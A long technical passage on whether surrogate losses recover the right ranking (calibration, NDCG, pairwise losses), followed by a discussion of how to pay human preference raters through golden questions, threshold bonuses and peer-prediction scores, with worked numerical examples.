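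Whether a surrogate loss leads to the right order is mathematically the same question as whether a scoring rule rewards the honest ranking. A reporter picks the report with the best expected score under its beliefs, just as a learner with enough data converges to the numbers with the lowest average loss under the frequencies in the data. The only difference is that the learner outputs numbers, which a decoding rule such as sorting turns into a ranking.

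### Calibrated losses

Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, give a general definition. Let p be the probabilities of the possible outcomes y, let u be the numbers the model outputs, and let ψ(y, u) be the surrogate loss. The surrogate is calibrated for a ranking measure if some decoding rule satisfies the following inequality for every p:

inf { E[ψ(y, u)] : u decodes to a ranking that is not best under p } > inf { E[ψ(y, u)] : any u }

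Here "inf" means the lowest value that the outputs can reach or approach. A learner that decodes to a wrong ranking must therefore have a surrogate loss that exceeds this lowest possible value by some definite amount. Ramaswamy and Agarwal show that this condition holds exactly when, whatever the distribution of the data, a learner whose surrogate loss approaches the minimum also approaches the best possible value of the ranking measure.

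With two items, many losses are lowest on average when the item most raters prefer has the higher score. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and let d be A's score minus B's. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−d)) when a rater prefers A and log(1 + e^d) when a rater prefers B. Its average is lowest at d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so A comes first. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − d) when a rater prefers A and max(0, 1 + d) when a rater prefers B. Its average is lowest at d = 1, as it would be if the share preferring A were anywhere between 50% and 100%. Minimizing the logistic loss therefore recovers the probability, much as the quadratic score does, while minimizing the hinge loss recovers only the order, much as the zero-one score does.

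Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed that a convex loss on the lead produces the right order for a single pair exactly when it has a well-defined downward slope at a lead of zero. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, found that losses that pass this test for each pair often fail to produce the right order for longer rankings.

### A geometric test

Ramaswamy and Agarwal's test for calibration compares two ways of grouping beliefs. The first groups beliefs for which the same ranking is best. These groups are the regions of a power diagram, as in Lambert and Shoham's theorem. The second groups beliefs for which the same output minimizes the surrogate loss. For the loss to be calibrated, each set of beliefs that share an output must lie within a single region. Otherwise, whatever ranking the output decodes to will not be best for at least one of those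 beliefs. Conversely, if a finite number of such sets cover every belief and each lies within one region, the loss is calibrated.

The Crammer–Singer loss, used to train models to choose among several classes, fails this test. Suppose the company trains a model to pick the best of three answers, A, B and C. The loss is 1 minus the best answer's lead over its highest-scoring rival, or zero if that lead is at least 1. If A has a 60% chance of being best, scores of 1, 0 and 0 give an expected loss of 0.8, while equal scores give 1.0, so the model learns to score A highest. If no answer has more than a 50% chance, equal scores give the lowest expected loss. The model then gives the same output whether the chances are 45%, 30% and 25% or 25%, 30% and 45%, although A is the right choice in the first case and C in the second.

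The same loss is calibrated for a different task, in which the model may decline to choose and receives half the penalty of a wrong choice for doing so. Declining is then correct whenever no answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. Whether a loss is calibrated therefore depends on the measure used to evaluate the model, just as whether a ranking is honest depends on the criterion for ordering.

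### How many numbers a model needs

One score per item may not carry enough information to find the best ranking. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the convex calibration dimension of a measure as the smallest number of outputs with which some convex loss can be calibrated for it, under any decoding rule. This dimension is always finite, because the probabilities of all outcomes are enough to find the best ranking under any measure. But outputting all of them may take a very large number of outputs, so Ramaswamy and Agarwal looked for tighter limits.

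| Measure | Outputs needed for r items | For 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | At most r | At most 10 |
| Pairwise disagreement | Between r(r − 1)/2 − 2 and r(r − 1)/2 | 43 to 45 |
| Average precision | Between r(r − 1)/2 − 4 and r(r + 1)/2 | 41 to 55 |

Pairwise disagreement counts the stated preferences that a ranking reverses. It generalizes Kendall tau distance to data where raters compare only some pairs.

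A ranking's expected NDCG depends on one expected normalized gain per item, so a model needs to learn at most one number per item. Expected pairwise disagreement depends on the balance of preferences for every pair, so the model has to learn nearly all of those balances separately. Average precision multiplies the relevance of different items together, so it also requires a number for nearly every pair. For a search engine ranking 100 pages, that means at most 100 numbers for NDCG and almost 5,000 for either of the other two measures.

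An earlier proof by Calauzènes and colleagues ruled out convex losses for pairwise disagreement, average precision and expected reciprocal rank when each item gets one score and the items are sorted by score. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's bounds go further for pairwise disagreement and average precision, showing that no other way of turning the scores into a ranking would help.

These bounds apply to losses that work for every possible belief. A company that knows its data follow a simpler pattern may need far fewer outputs.

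### Pairwise losses that learn the wrong order

Duchi and colleagues give a computational reason why scoring and sorting fails for pairwise disagreement. Finding the ranking with the least expected disagreement is NP-hard. A computer can minimize most convex losses quickly, and because there are only finitely many rankings, a close approximation to the minimum is enough to identify the best one. Minimizing a calibrated convex loss with one score per item would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so no such loss can exist unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. The argument doesn't apply to a model with an output for every pair, but only because the hard search moves to the decoding step, where a program still has to find the best ranking from the pairwise balances.

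Duchi and colleagues prove that the usual convex pairwise losses fail even when the data have no cycles and the best order is obvious. They define a "low-noise" case using net preferences. An item's net preference over another is the number of comparisons it wins against that item minus the number it loses. If A has a net preference over B, and B over C, then A's net preference over C must be at least as large as the other two combined. This condition rules out cycles and makes the best order easy to read off.

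One of their proofs uses an example in which, out of every 100 comparisons, A beats B in 25, B beats C in 1, A beats C in 50 and C beats A in 24. The net preferences are 25 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 26 for A over C, so the data are low-noise. The best order is A, B, C, which contradicts 24 comparisons. Minimizing the logistic loss gives A a score of 0, B −3.26 and C −0.79. Sorting by these scores gives A, C, B, which contradicts 25 comparisons.

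No other convex loss on the winner's lead would do better here. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the steepness of the loss at that lead. Because the loss is convex, this force never grows as the lead grows. When the total loss is at its minimum, the forces on each item balance.

Suppose the minimum did have the order A, B, C, and let f be the force from one win by A over B.

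1. B loses to A 25 times and beats C once, so the single win over C must push with a force of 25f.
2. A's lead over C is larger than its lead over B, so each of A's 50 wins over C pushes with at most f. The total upward force on A is at most 75f.
3. When C beats A, the winner has the lower score, so the force is at least as strong as when B beats C, which is 25f. The 24 wins by C push A down with at least 600f.

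The forces on A cannot balance, so the loss cannot be at its minimum when the order is A, B, C. Duchi and colleagues extend the result to losses that weight comparisons by the strength of the preference and to losses that require a larger lead for a stronger preference.

In this example the mistake adds only one contradicted comparison in 100, but it can add more. If A beats B 21 times, B beats C 8 times, A beats C 50 times and C beats A 21 times, the data are still low-noise. The logistic loss gives A, B and C scores of 0, −1.35 and −1.18, which again puts C above B even though B won all eight of their comparisons. The resulting order, A, C, B, contradicts 29 comparisons, while A, B, C would contradict only 21.

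The logistic loss fails here because no Bradley–Terry model fits the data. A always beats B and B always beats C, yet A beats C only about 70% of the time. If the comparisons did follow a Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss would recover the right order no matter how often each pair appeared. Without that assumption, it can fail even when all pairs are compared equally often. The logistic fit then orders items by total wins, like a Borda count, and that order can disagree with more comparisons than necessary.

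### Combining the data first

To fix this, Duchi and colleagues propose combining many raters' preferences before computing the loss. For each pair, the company can subtract the losses from the wins and keep only the net preference. In the first example, the 24 wins by C over A cancel 24 of A's 50 wins over C, leaving three net preferences that all agree with the order A, B, C. A convex loss weighted by these net preferences has no term that favors a different order. It is calibrated for pairwise disagreement whenever the net preferences contain no cycle, even if the data are not low-noise.

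Both versions add up a loss for each pair, so the change is easy to miss in the formula. The ordinary version penalizes both A's wins over C and C's wins over A, and its minimum is a compromise between them. The combined version first subtracts one set of wins from the other, then penalizes only going against the majority.

Another way to combine the comparisons is to turn them into a number for each item and train on those numbers. The number could be the item's average log-odds of beating each of the others, or its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Complete data of this kind allow calibrated losses for NDCG. But the method of combining the comparisons determines which ranking counts as best, and Duchi and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether the numbers represent the raters' judgments well.

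Clicks can also supply these numbers. If users read down a list and click the first result that satisfies them, a page's chance of satisfying a user is its clicks divided by the number of times users reached it. Sorting by these chances maximizes expected reciprocal rank if each page satisfies users independently of the others. Pages for the "jaguar" query don't, so combining the clicks discards the correlation that the best ranking depends on.

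Duchi and colleagues tested their approach on 10,000 queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine, with about 100 results each. They simulated comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model based on the results' relevance grades, and trained linear models to achieve a high NDCG. One model used the ordinary logistic loss on single comparisons, and another used a squared loss on scores computed from groups of k comparisons. The logistic loss did better when k was small, because scores from small groups were too noisy. The squared loss did better when k was larger, and its advantage grew as they raised the total number of comparisons from 200,000 to 1.6 million.

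The experiment shows that combining can help in practice, but it is weak evidence for the theorem about wrong orders. When comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model, the logistic loss would also find the right order if the linear model being trained could represent it. The difference more likely comes from how each loss uses a linear model that cannot fit every query.

### The condition for NDCG

For NDCG, one score per item is enough if the loss makes the model learn the right score. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang found the exact condition in 2011, and Chaudhuri and Tewari (2016), in *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback*, restate it. Let G(R) be the list of gains for the relevance grades R, and let Z(R) be the highest DCG that any ranking could achieve with them. A loss is calibrated for NDCG if and only if, for every distribution of grades, its unique best scores are

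s* = g( E[ G(R) / Z(R) ] )

where g is an invertible function that preserves order. The scores do not have to equal the expected normalized gains, but they must put the items in the same order.

A model trained with squared loss learns the mean of whatever it is trying to predict, because the mean has the lowest average squared error. A model fitted to grades therefore learns expected grades, while one fitted to gains learns expected gains, and sorting by expected gains gives the right order for DCG. For NDCG, the company must divide each gain by Z(R) before training. In the earlier normalization example, a model fitted to gains would put A first, while one fitted to normalized gains would put B first, as NDCG requires.

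A loss can take the whole list into account and still not be calibrated. ListNet, a widely cited listwise method, converts the grades into shares that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e^(grade), and trains the model's scores to reproduce those shares. The scores that minimize the expected loss therefore sort items by their average share. In the same example, there is a 40% chance that A has grade 2 and B has grade 0, and a 60% chance that A has grade 0 and B has grade 1. The average shares are about 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, so ListNet puts A first, but expected NDCG is higher with B first. Chaudhuri and Tewari list ListNet, the hinge loss of a pairwise method called RankSVM, and ordinary squared loss as popular losses that are not calibrated for NDCG.

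A pairwise loss can meet the condition if it has the right weights. Duchi and colleagues describe one that compares each item's score with every other item's and weights those comparisons by the item's own normalized gain. Whether a loss meets the condition depends only on its formula and the distribution of the data, so the same test applies when training a language model.

A calibrated loss can also require data the company cannot get. Dividing by Z(R) requires a grade for every item in the list, but users may rate only the answer at the top. Chaudhuri and Tewari study a system that learns from such ratings one list at a time, when the lists and grades can arrive in any pattern. They prove that, for any loss calibrated for NDCG, no learning method can guarantee that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. A method that uses ordinary squared loss can guarantee this by occasionally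 showing a random ranking to learn about other items. The company may therefore have to choose between a loss that targets the right order and one it can learn from.

### What calibration leaves open

Most of this theory dates from 2010 to 2018 and assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. With finite data, the size of the penalty for a wrong order also matters. If raters prefer A to B 51% of the time, scoring them equally gives a logistic loss only about 0.0002 above the minimum. A learner that close to the minimum could still put B slightly ahead, which would raise its rate of disagreement with the raters from 49% to 51%.

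Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, study this relationship using a calibration function. For each amount of prediction error, this function gives the smallest excess surrogate loss that can accompany an error at least that large. In the standard guarantee they use, the number of training steps grows with the inverse square of the function, so halving its value quadruples the steps. When there are very many possible rankings, a calibrated loss may need more steps than any computer can carry out. They also show that an uncalibrated loss can be better if training with it is much faster and the remaining error is small, and they note that such losses often work well in practice.

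Even with unlimited data, a loss that is calibrated for any single pair can favor the wrong ordering if the model is too simple to treat different kinds of pair separately. Suppose a model can score an answer only by multiplying its length by a constant. In 90% of comparisons the two answers differ by one sentence, and raters prefer the longer one 60% of the time. In the other 10% they differ by ten sentences, and raters prefer the shorter one 90% of the time. Rewarding length would predict 55% of the preferences correctly. The logistic loss instead leads the model to penalize length, which predicts only 45%, because changing the constant shifts the score gap ten times as much when the answers differ by ten sentences.

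Calibration also takes the data as given. Duchi and colleagues assume that preferences are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and define the best ranking by that distribution. Suppose 55 of every 100 raters prefer A to B, but 10 of those 55 report the opposite because they expect a bonus for agreeing with others. Minimizing the logistic loss then gives A a score 0.20 below B's. Collecting more reports of the same kind would make the model more likely to rank B first.

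## Checking raters on comparisons with known answers

A company that cannot wait for a later outcome can test its raters while they work. It hides some comparisons whose answers it already knows, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. It then counts how often each rater's choices match those answers and pays a bonus based on the count.

### Ten checks in a hundred comparisons

Suppose a rater receives 100 comparisons, ten of which are golden questions with known answers. Reading a comparison carefully costs the rater 9 cents' worth of effort and gives a 95% chance of matching the known answer. Guessing costs nothing and matches half the time. The company pays a fixed amount for each match on a golden question.

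If the rater can't tell which comparisons are golden, each one has a 10% chance of counting. With $2 per match, careful reading raises expected pay by 0.10 × $2 × 0.45, or 9 cents, which just covers the effort. Any larger payment makes it worthwhile to read every comparison, including the 90 that the company never checks. In general, careful reading pays when

share of checks × payment per match × gain in accuracy > cost of reading

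A rater who can recognize the golden questions will read only those. That takes 90 cents of effort instead of $9 and earns the same expected bonus. Raising the payment doesn't help, because the other 90 comparisons can't affect the bonus.

The company can check less often if it pays more per match. With a single golden question, it would have to pay $20. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show that if raters care only about their average pay, the company loses nothing by checking so little, provided it can set base pay freely. But a rater who guesses every time still earns an average of $10 from the golden question, and the company can't recover all of that by lowering base pay if base pay would have to go below zero.

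Many companies instead pay one bonus to anyone who reaches a threshold. Suppose a rater gets $12 for matching at least eight of the ten known answers. A rater who reads every comparison carefully earns the bonus 99% of the time, while one who guesses on every comparison earns it 5% of the time. The bonus therefore seems large enough to discourage guessing on everything, but the most profitable choice is to read about 89% of the comparisons and guess on the rest, which still earns the bonus 93% of the time.

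More checks can make this worse. If the job is ten times as large, with 1,000 comparisons, 100 checks and a $120 bonus for at least 80 matches, the rater does best by reading only 81% of the comparisons, and earns the bonus 98% of the time. A longer test measures care more precisely, so the rater needs a smaller safety margin. With still more checks, the share read would fall toward 67%, which produces 80% matches on average. A company that adds checks therefore has to raise the threshold.

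### What the company loses by not seeing effort

In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, a rater gives each comparison full attention with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The rater chooses η after seeing the payment terms. Each further increase in η takes at least as much effort as the last, and the rater dislikes pay that depends on luck. The company's payoff falls short of what it could get if it observed η directly, mostly because a cautious rater requires extra pay for accepting an uncertain bonus.

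With n checks, the shortfall is of order 1/n if the company pays per match, and of order 1/√(n log n) if it pays a single bonus for passing a threshold. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 25% of its earlier size with per-match pay and to about 44% with the bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can make the shortfall shrink faster than order 1/n.

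Paying per match does better because luck averages out over many checks. A threshold bonus pays all or nothing based on the same count, and the rater moves closer to the threshold as n grows, so the risk of missing the bonus falls slowly. Frick and colleagues found earlier that the shortfall under a threshold bonus shrinks exponentially, but their raters could choose only among a fixed list of effort levels. A rater who must read either everything or half, for example, can't save effort by skipping one more comparison, as a real rater can.

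In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the threshold result to a broad family of tests in which the company estimates the rater's care from the checks and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The extension also covers jobs where people write answers instead of choosing between them. Both groups of researchers leave rankings of several items to future work. The obvious extension is to have the rater rank four answers when the company knows the right order of one pair. A rater who can't tell which pair is the check has a reason to order all six pairs carefully.

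### Expert labels and repeated comparisons

If an expert supplies the known answers, the chance that a rater matches the expert is (1 + cη)/2. Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive rater prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does.

When both chances are 90%, c is 0.64 and an attentive rater matches the expert 82% of the time. When both are 60%, the rater matches the expert 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated these preferences for four datasets used to train language models. On three of them, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 inspected comparisons to separate careful raters from careless ones with reasonable reliability. The researchers point out that if a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that can afford that much inspection could hire the experts to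 do the labeling.

One proposal is to show the rater some comparisons twice and check whether the two choices agree. In the simulations, an attentive rater repeats the same choice 99% of the time, regardless of how evenly the wider population is divided. For a rater who attends to 90% of comparisons, one repeated comparison carries about seven times as much statistical information about effort as one expert label in the 82% case. Under payment per match, the company would need about seven times as many expert labels as repeated comparisons to reach the same shortfall. The advantage is largest for close calls, where expert labels provide almost no information about effort. These results come from calculations with assumed costs and preferences, not from observing paid raters.

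The calculations also assume that careless raters choose at random, which is the method's weak point. A rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either one, and so will a rater who remembers the earlier choice and repeats it. Expert labels catch the first shortcut whenever the expert prefers the shorter answer, so a company would be unwise to rely on repeated comparisons alone.

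### Choosing the golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. A mismatch on a toss-up question is little evidence of low effort, and answers to questions that look different show only how carefully raters treat those questions. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because raters can get around a small set, for instance by telling each other which questions to watch for.

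To find candidates, they use a reward model, a model trained on preference comparisons to score each answer. They select the comparisons where it is most confident and suggest that human experts then review them. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model agreed with more than 90% of the recorded labels in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

They tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of them golden, and earned a bonus of half the base payment if they got both golden ones right. For 45 people, the golden comparisons looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two comparisons included an instruction to select a particular answer.

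| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the explicit instructions. With so few people and only seven other comparisons each, a difference of four points could easily be chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues interpret it as a sign that hidden checks influence behavior more strongly, but a wider gap may only mean that these checks sort people better. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether paying for matches makes people more careful. It also can't show how raters treat close calls, because the seven other comparisons had fairly clear answers.

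### Whose answer the checks reward

Paying raters for matching known answers rewards them for predicting the checker's answers. This may be what the company wants on factual questions, but on matters of taste, raters can earn less by giving their honest opinions.

Suppose the rater prefers a blunt answer but thinks there is an 80% chance that the checker preferred the polite one. With a 10% chance of a check and $2 per match, choosing the blunt answer earns 4 cents on average and choosing the polite one earns 16, so the rater gains 12 cents by misreporting. Because the rater can't tell where the checks are, this applies to every such comparison. Hiding the checks therefore encourages the rater to imitate the checker throughout the job, as well as to read carefully.

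Disagreement with the expert can even remove a rater's reason to make an effort. If an attentive rater would choose the first answer 20% of the time and the expert would choose it 80% of the time, c is −0.36. The rater would then match the expert only 32% of the time by working carefully and honestly, compared with 50% by flipping a coin.

Liu, Cai and colleagues would limit the golden questions to cases where almost everyone agrees, so that honest raters rarely lose money for their tastes. But raters may notice that the company never checks close calls. They can then give their honest opinion on those, or guess, without penalty. A rater who wants to steer the trained model can answer the clear-cut questions correctly and misreport on the close calls. Including some contested golden questions would again give raters a reason to read the close calls, but it would also bring back the pressure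 to imitate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues think the main reason to use repeated comparisons is that raters differ in taste, and a rater with unusual but stable opinions still passes. Repeated comparisons are the better check for subjective work, as long as the company has another way to catch raters who follow a fixed shortcut.

Neither method works for ordinary chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers, because the company doesn't control what they ask and can't make them answer twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead generate the two answers with different models and record how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer. If attentive users do so 70% of the time, a user who does so half the time is probably clicking at random. Cai and Li use this estimate of each user's attentiveness to filter the data, and they don't pay users. Taste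 is a problem here too, because a user who honestly likes the weaker model's style looks the same as one who isn't paying attention.

### How people respond to incentive-compatible payment

Experiments give reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far, that people work out which report pays best and then submit it. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested various social and financial incentives on workers analyzing written content in an online labor market. Most had weak effects on accuracy. In the schemes that helped, workers were asked to think about how their peers would respond, with money attached to it, a kind of payment covered in the next section. The results also depended considerably on the difficulty of the task.

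Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining a proper scoring rule in detail can make people's reports less truthful. They told students the chance, such as 20%, that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and asked them to report it. The experimenters therefore knew what an honest report would be.

Each participant's chance of winning $8 was their score under a version of the quadratic score from the first section. Reporting honestly gives the best chance of winning, however cautious someone is about money. All participants heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payment.

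| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of the rule as well | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

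When the exact chances were on screen, false reports tended to move toward 50%. Danz and colleagues attribute this to the payment itself. A student who knows the chance of red is 80% but reports 70% lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, and raises the chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue from 36% to 51%. Many people apparently prefer this. In a separate test, 162 participants chose directly among the same pairs of chances with no mention of beliefs, and most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

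*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull toward the center by reanalyzing the original data, which checks the calculations but not whether other people would behave the same way. Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a new online sample under an ordinary quadratic score, where 39.2% of reports were false among participants who saw the numbers and 25.6% among those who did not. In a comparison described in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that elaborate incentive-compatible payments did not always produce better data than asking people for their beliefs without payment.

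Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, where a false report lowers the chance of winning by more. If the student only has to name the more likely urn and wins the prize when right, an honest answer wins 80% of the time and a false one 20%. Two versions of a study of gender and competition give this some support. In the original, Niederle and Vesterlund paid participants for correctly guessing their own rank in a group of four and found that men were more confident than women. Danz and colleagues repeated the study but asked participants to report probabilities. Among the 74 participants who did not see the payment numbers, men put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Among the 68 who saw them, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

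A ranking is also a coarse question, but a rater can still hedge when the score counts several pairs. Take the earlier rater who is sure that B is better than C, and thinks A has a 55% chance of beating both and a 45% chance of losing to both. The ranking A, B, C gets either three pairs right or one, for an average of 2.1. The ranking B, A, C always gets exactly two right. A cautious rater may prefer the certain two and put A in the middle, much as the students moved their reports toward 50%.

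The certain option disappears if we pick one pair at random and pay a single prize when that pair is in the right order. The ranking A, B, C then wins 70% of the time and B, A, C wins 67%, so in theory even a cautious rater should report A, B, C. But the students were paid on the same principle, and many of them accepted a slightly lower overall chance of winning in order to do better in the less likely case.

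## Paying raters for agreement with other raters

A company that has no known answers can still compare its raters with one another. Economists call it peer prediction when each rater's pay depends on how their report relates to other raters' reports. The simplest version, output agreement, pays a rater whenever their answer matches another rater's answer to the same question.

### Why agreement can reward the popular answer

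Suppose all the raters know that answer A came from a stronger chatbot than answer B, so they start out 90% sure that A is better. Each rater then reads both answers and forms an impression, which favors the better answer 70% of the time. A rater whose impression favors B is still 79% sure that A is better. If a peer reports their own impression, the chance that the peer says A is 0.79 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.3, or 62%, so the rater earns more on average by saying A.

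If the raters instead start out thinking either answer is equally likely to be better, the same impression lowers a rater's belief that A is better to 30%. The peer then has only a 42% chance of saying A, so the rater does best by saying B.

Frongillo and Witkowski (2017) state in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* that output agreement rewards reporting one's signal exactly when, after every possible signal, the rater thinks a peer is more likely to have seen that signal than any other. They also show that the payments that reward reporting signals correspond to power diagrams, as in the earlier theorem about multiple-choice questions, with the peer's report in place of the later outcome. The rater's belief after each signal must lie in that signal's cell.

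One remedy is to pay more for matching on a rarer answer. In the first example, 66% of impressions favor A and 34% favor B. If the company pays 1/0.66 for a match on A and 1/0.34 for a match on B, a rater whose impression favors B expects 0.94 from saying A and 1.12 from saying B. But the company has to know these frequencies, which may differ for every pair of answers.

No payment of this kind works for every starting belief. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) considers two raters who reach the same belief after different observations. One starts out 62% sure of A and becomes 79% sure after forming an impression that favors A. The other starts out more sure of A but drops to 79% after forming an impression that favors B. Both now expect the same payment from each reply, so they have the same best reply, and it can match only one rater's impression.

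### Impressions or beliefs

The rater who says A despite an impression favoring B may be answering the question "Which answer is better?" honestly, since they think A is 79% likely to be better. Frongillo and Witkowski count a report as truthful only if it gives the rater's signal, which here favors B. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, use a broader definition, under which a truthful rater may answer a question instead of stating a signal. They find that output agreement elicits what the raters know in common, and that unless the raters' information is restricted, no payment scheme without verification can do much better.

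The company usually learns more from raters' impressions than from their beliefs. If all raters state their beliefs, they all say A whatever they have read, and the company learns nothing. If 100 raters report independent impressions and B is better, about 70 will say B, which is more than enough to overturn the initial 90% belief in A.

The dispute doesn't matter when the raters have no initial reason to favor either answer. In that case, a rater whose impression favors B believes B is better and expects a peer to say so.

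### A score for agreeing rankings

The payment that Chen and colleagues propose for rankings relies on this kind of even start. If M is the number of items and d(r, r′) is the Kendall tau distance between two rankings, a rater who submits r earns

score = sum over all peers of [ M(M − 1)/2 − 2 × d(r, peer's ranking) ]

Each pair of answers that the rater and a peer put in the same order adds 1, and each pair they put in opposite orders subtracts 1. With four answers, each peer contributes between −6 and 6. If three peers submit A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and B, C, A, D, a rater who submits A, B, C, D earns 6 + 4 + 2, or 12.

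Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the raters' information meets three requirements.

Before reading the items, raters must consider every way of assigning a given set of qualities to them equally likely. For example, raters may expect one excellent answer and three poor ones, but they can't have a reason to think that A is the excellent one.

Each rater must also judge all the items in the same way, so that swapping two items' true qualities would swap the rater's signals about them. Some raters' signals can be noisier than others'.

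The third requirement is stochastic order consistency. Let θ list the items' true qualities and x list a rater's signals. Whenever x and θ put items i and j in the same order,

P(x | θ) ≥ P(x with the signals for i and j swapped | θ)

In other words, swapping two signals into the wrong order can never make them more likely. Suppose A's true value is 6 and B's is 5, and a rater perceives each with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Perceiving 6.5 for A and 5.2 for B is then about 3.7 times as likely as the reverse. The Thurstone, Mallows and Plackett–Luce models all meet this requirement. Some models with very heavy-tailed noise don't, because extreme errors are common enough that the wrong order can be more likely than the right one.

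Under these conditions, a rater who perceives A as better than B expects that an honest peer will more likely than not agree. This is because each rater tends to pick the better item, and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. If the rater orders a pair correctly 70% of the time and the peer does so 60% of the time, they agree 54% of the time, so a noisy peer weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't reverse it.

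The score is a sum over pairs, so the rater does best by ordering each pair according to their signals. These pairwise choices always form a single ranking because the signals can be sorted, so the cyclic beliefs that made Kendall tau difficult to optimize don't arise. Ranking by expected quality, by expected rank or by the chance of being best gives the same order as the signals, so the choice of criterion doesn't matter here either.

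This changes if a rater reads some answers more carefully than others. In the earlier example, where the rater skimmed one answer and carefully checked the other, the checked answer had the lower grade but the higher expected quality. Peers who read both answers equally carefully are more likely to rank the checked answer first, so the payment rewards the rater for ordering by expected quality instead of by grade.

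### Better odds at every threshold

Honesty also makes the rater at least as likely to reach any given score as any misreport would, a property called first-order stochastic dominance. So honesty is still best for a rater who needs a minimum score or dislikes risk. Chen and colleagues prove the dominance result using bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighboring items.

1. Start with any dishonest ranking. Find two neighbors whose order contradicts the rater's signals, and swap them. Repeating this leads to the honest ranking in at most M(M − 1)/2 swaps.
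2. Each swap changes the order of only one pair. Let L be the number of peers who order that pair as the rater's signals do, minus the number who order it the other way.
3. Hold fixed everything about the peers' signals except which of the two items each peer prefers. The rater's score is then a constant minus L before the swap, and the same constant plus L after it.
4. For any positive number d, L is at least as likely to equal d as −d, because the rater's signals are evidence about the true order and the peers lean toward that order too. The swap therefore attaches the higher of two possible scores to the more likely case, which can't reduce the chance of reaching any threshold.

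Suppose a rater's signal is the ranking A, B, C, and all six true orders were equally likely beforehand. The signals of the rater and one honest peer follow a Mallows model in which each additional pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The possible scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3.

| Report | Chance of scoring 3 | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least −1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
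| A, B, C (honest) | 24% | 62% | 89% | 0.50 |
| B, A, C | 19% | 56% | 86% | 0.24 |
| B, C, A | 14% | 44% | 81% | −0.24 |
| C, B, A | 11% | 38% | 76% | −0.50 |

The honest ranking does best in every column, so the rater has no reason to hedge. The cautious rater in an earlier example, who put A in the middle, gave the order B, C, A a 45% chance and A, C, B no chance. Under stochastic order consistency, a rater whose signal is A, B, C must think a peer is more likely to report A, C, B than B, C, A.

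Chen and colleagues also show that the condition is hard to do without. If some signal violates it, they can construct a case with two possible true orders and a perfectly informed peer. In that case, any fixed score that rewards agreement and treats all items alike pays the rater more for swapping two items. The score therefore fails to elicit the signal, but it still rewards the rater for stating their belief, because the rater knows the signal is misleading and thinks the swapped order is more likely to be right.

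### When all the raters submit the same list

These guarantees assume that the peers are honest. If all raters submit the answers in alphabetical order, they agree perfectly and earn the highest possible score without having to read the answers, and no rater gains by deviating alone. In the three-item example, each peer then contributes 3 points, compared with an average of 0.50 when raters are honest.

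To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest showing the items to each rater under random labels. If the items are chatbot answers, the company can shuffle and rephrase them. Raters who rank alphabetically then produce unrelated rankings, and their average score falls to zero.

They prove that honest reporting pays at least as much as any other joint strategy if the raters can't coordinate on labels. Suppose a rater and a peer each report the order their signals suggest for a pair with probability 75%, and otherwise reverse it. Each rater's reversals multiply the average score for the pair by 2 × 0.75 − 1, or one half, so together they reduce it to a quarter of its honest value.

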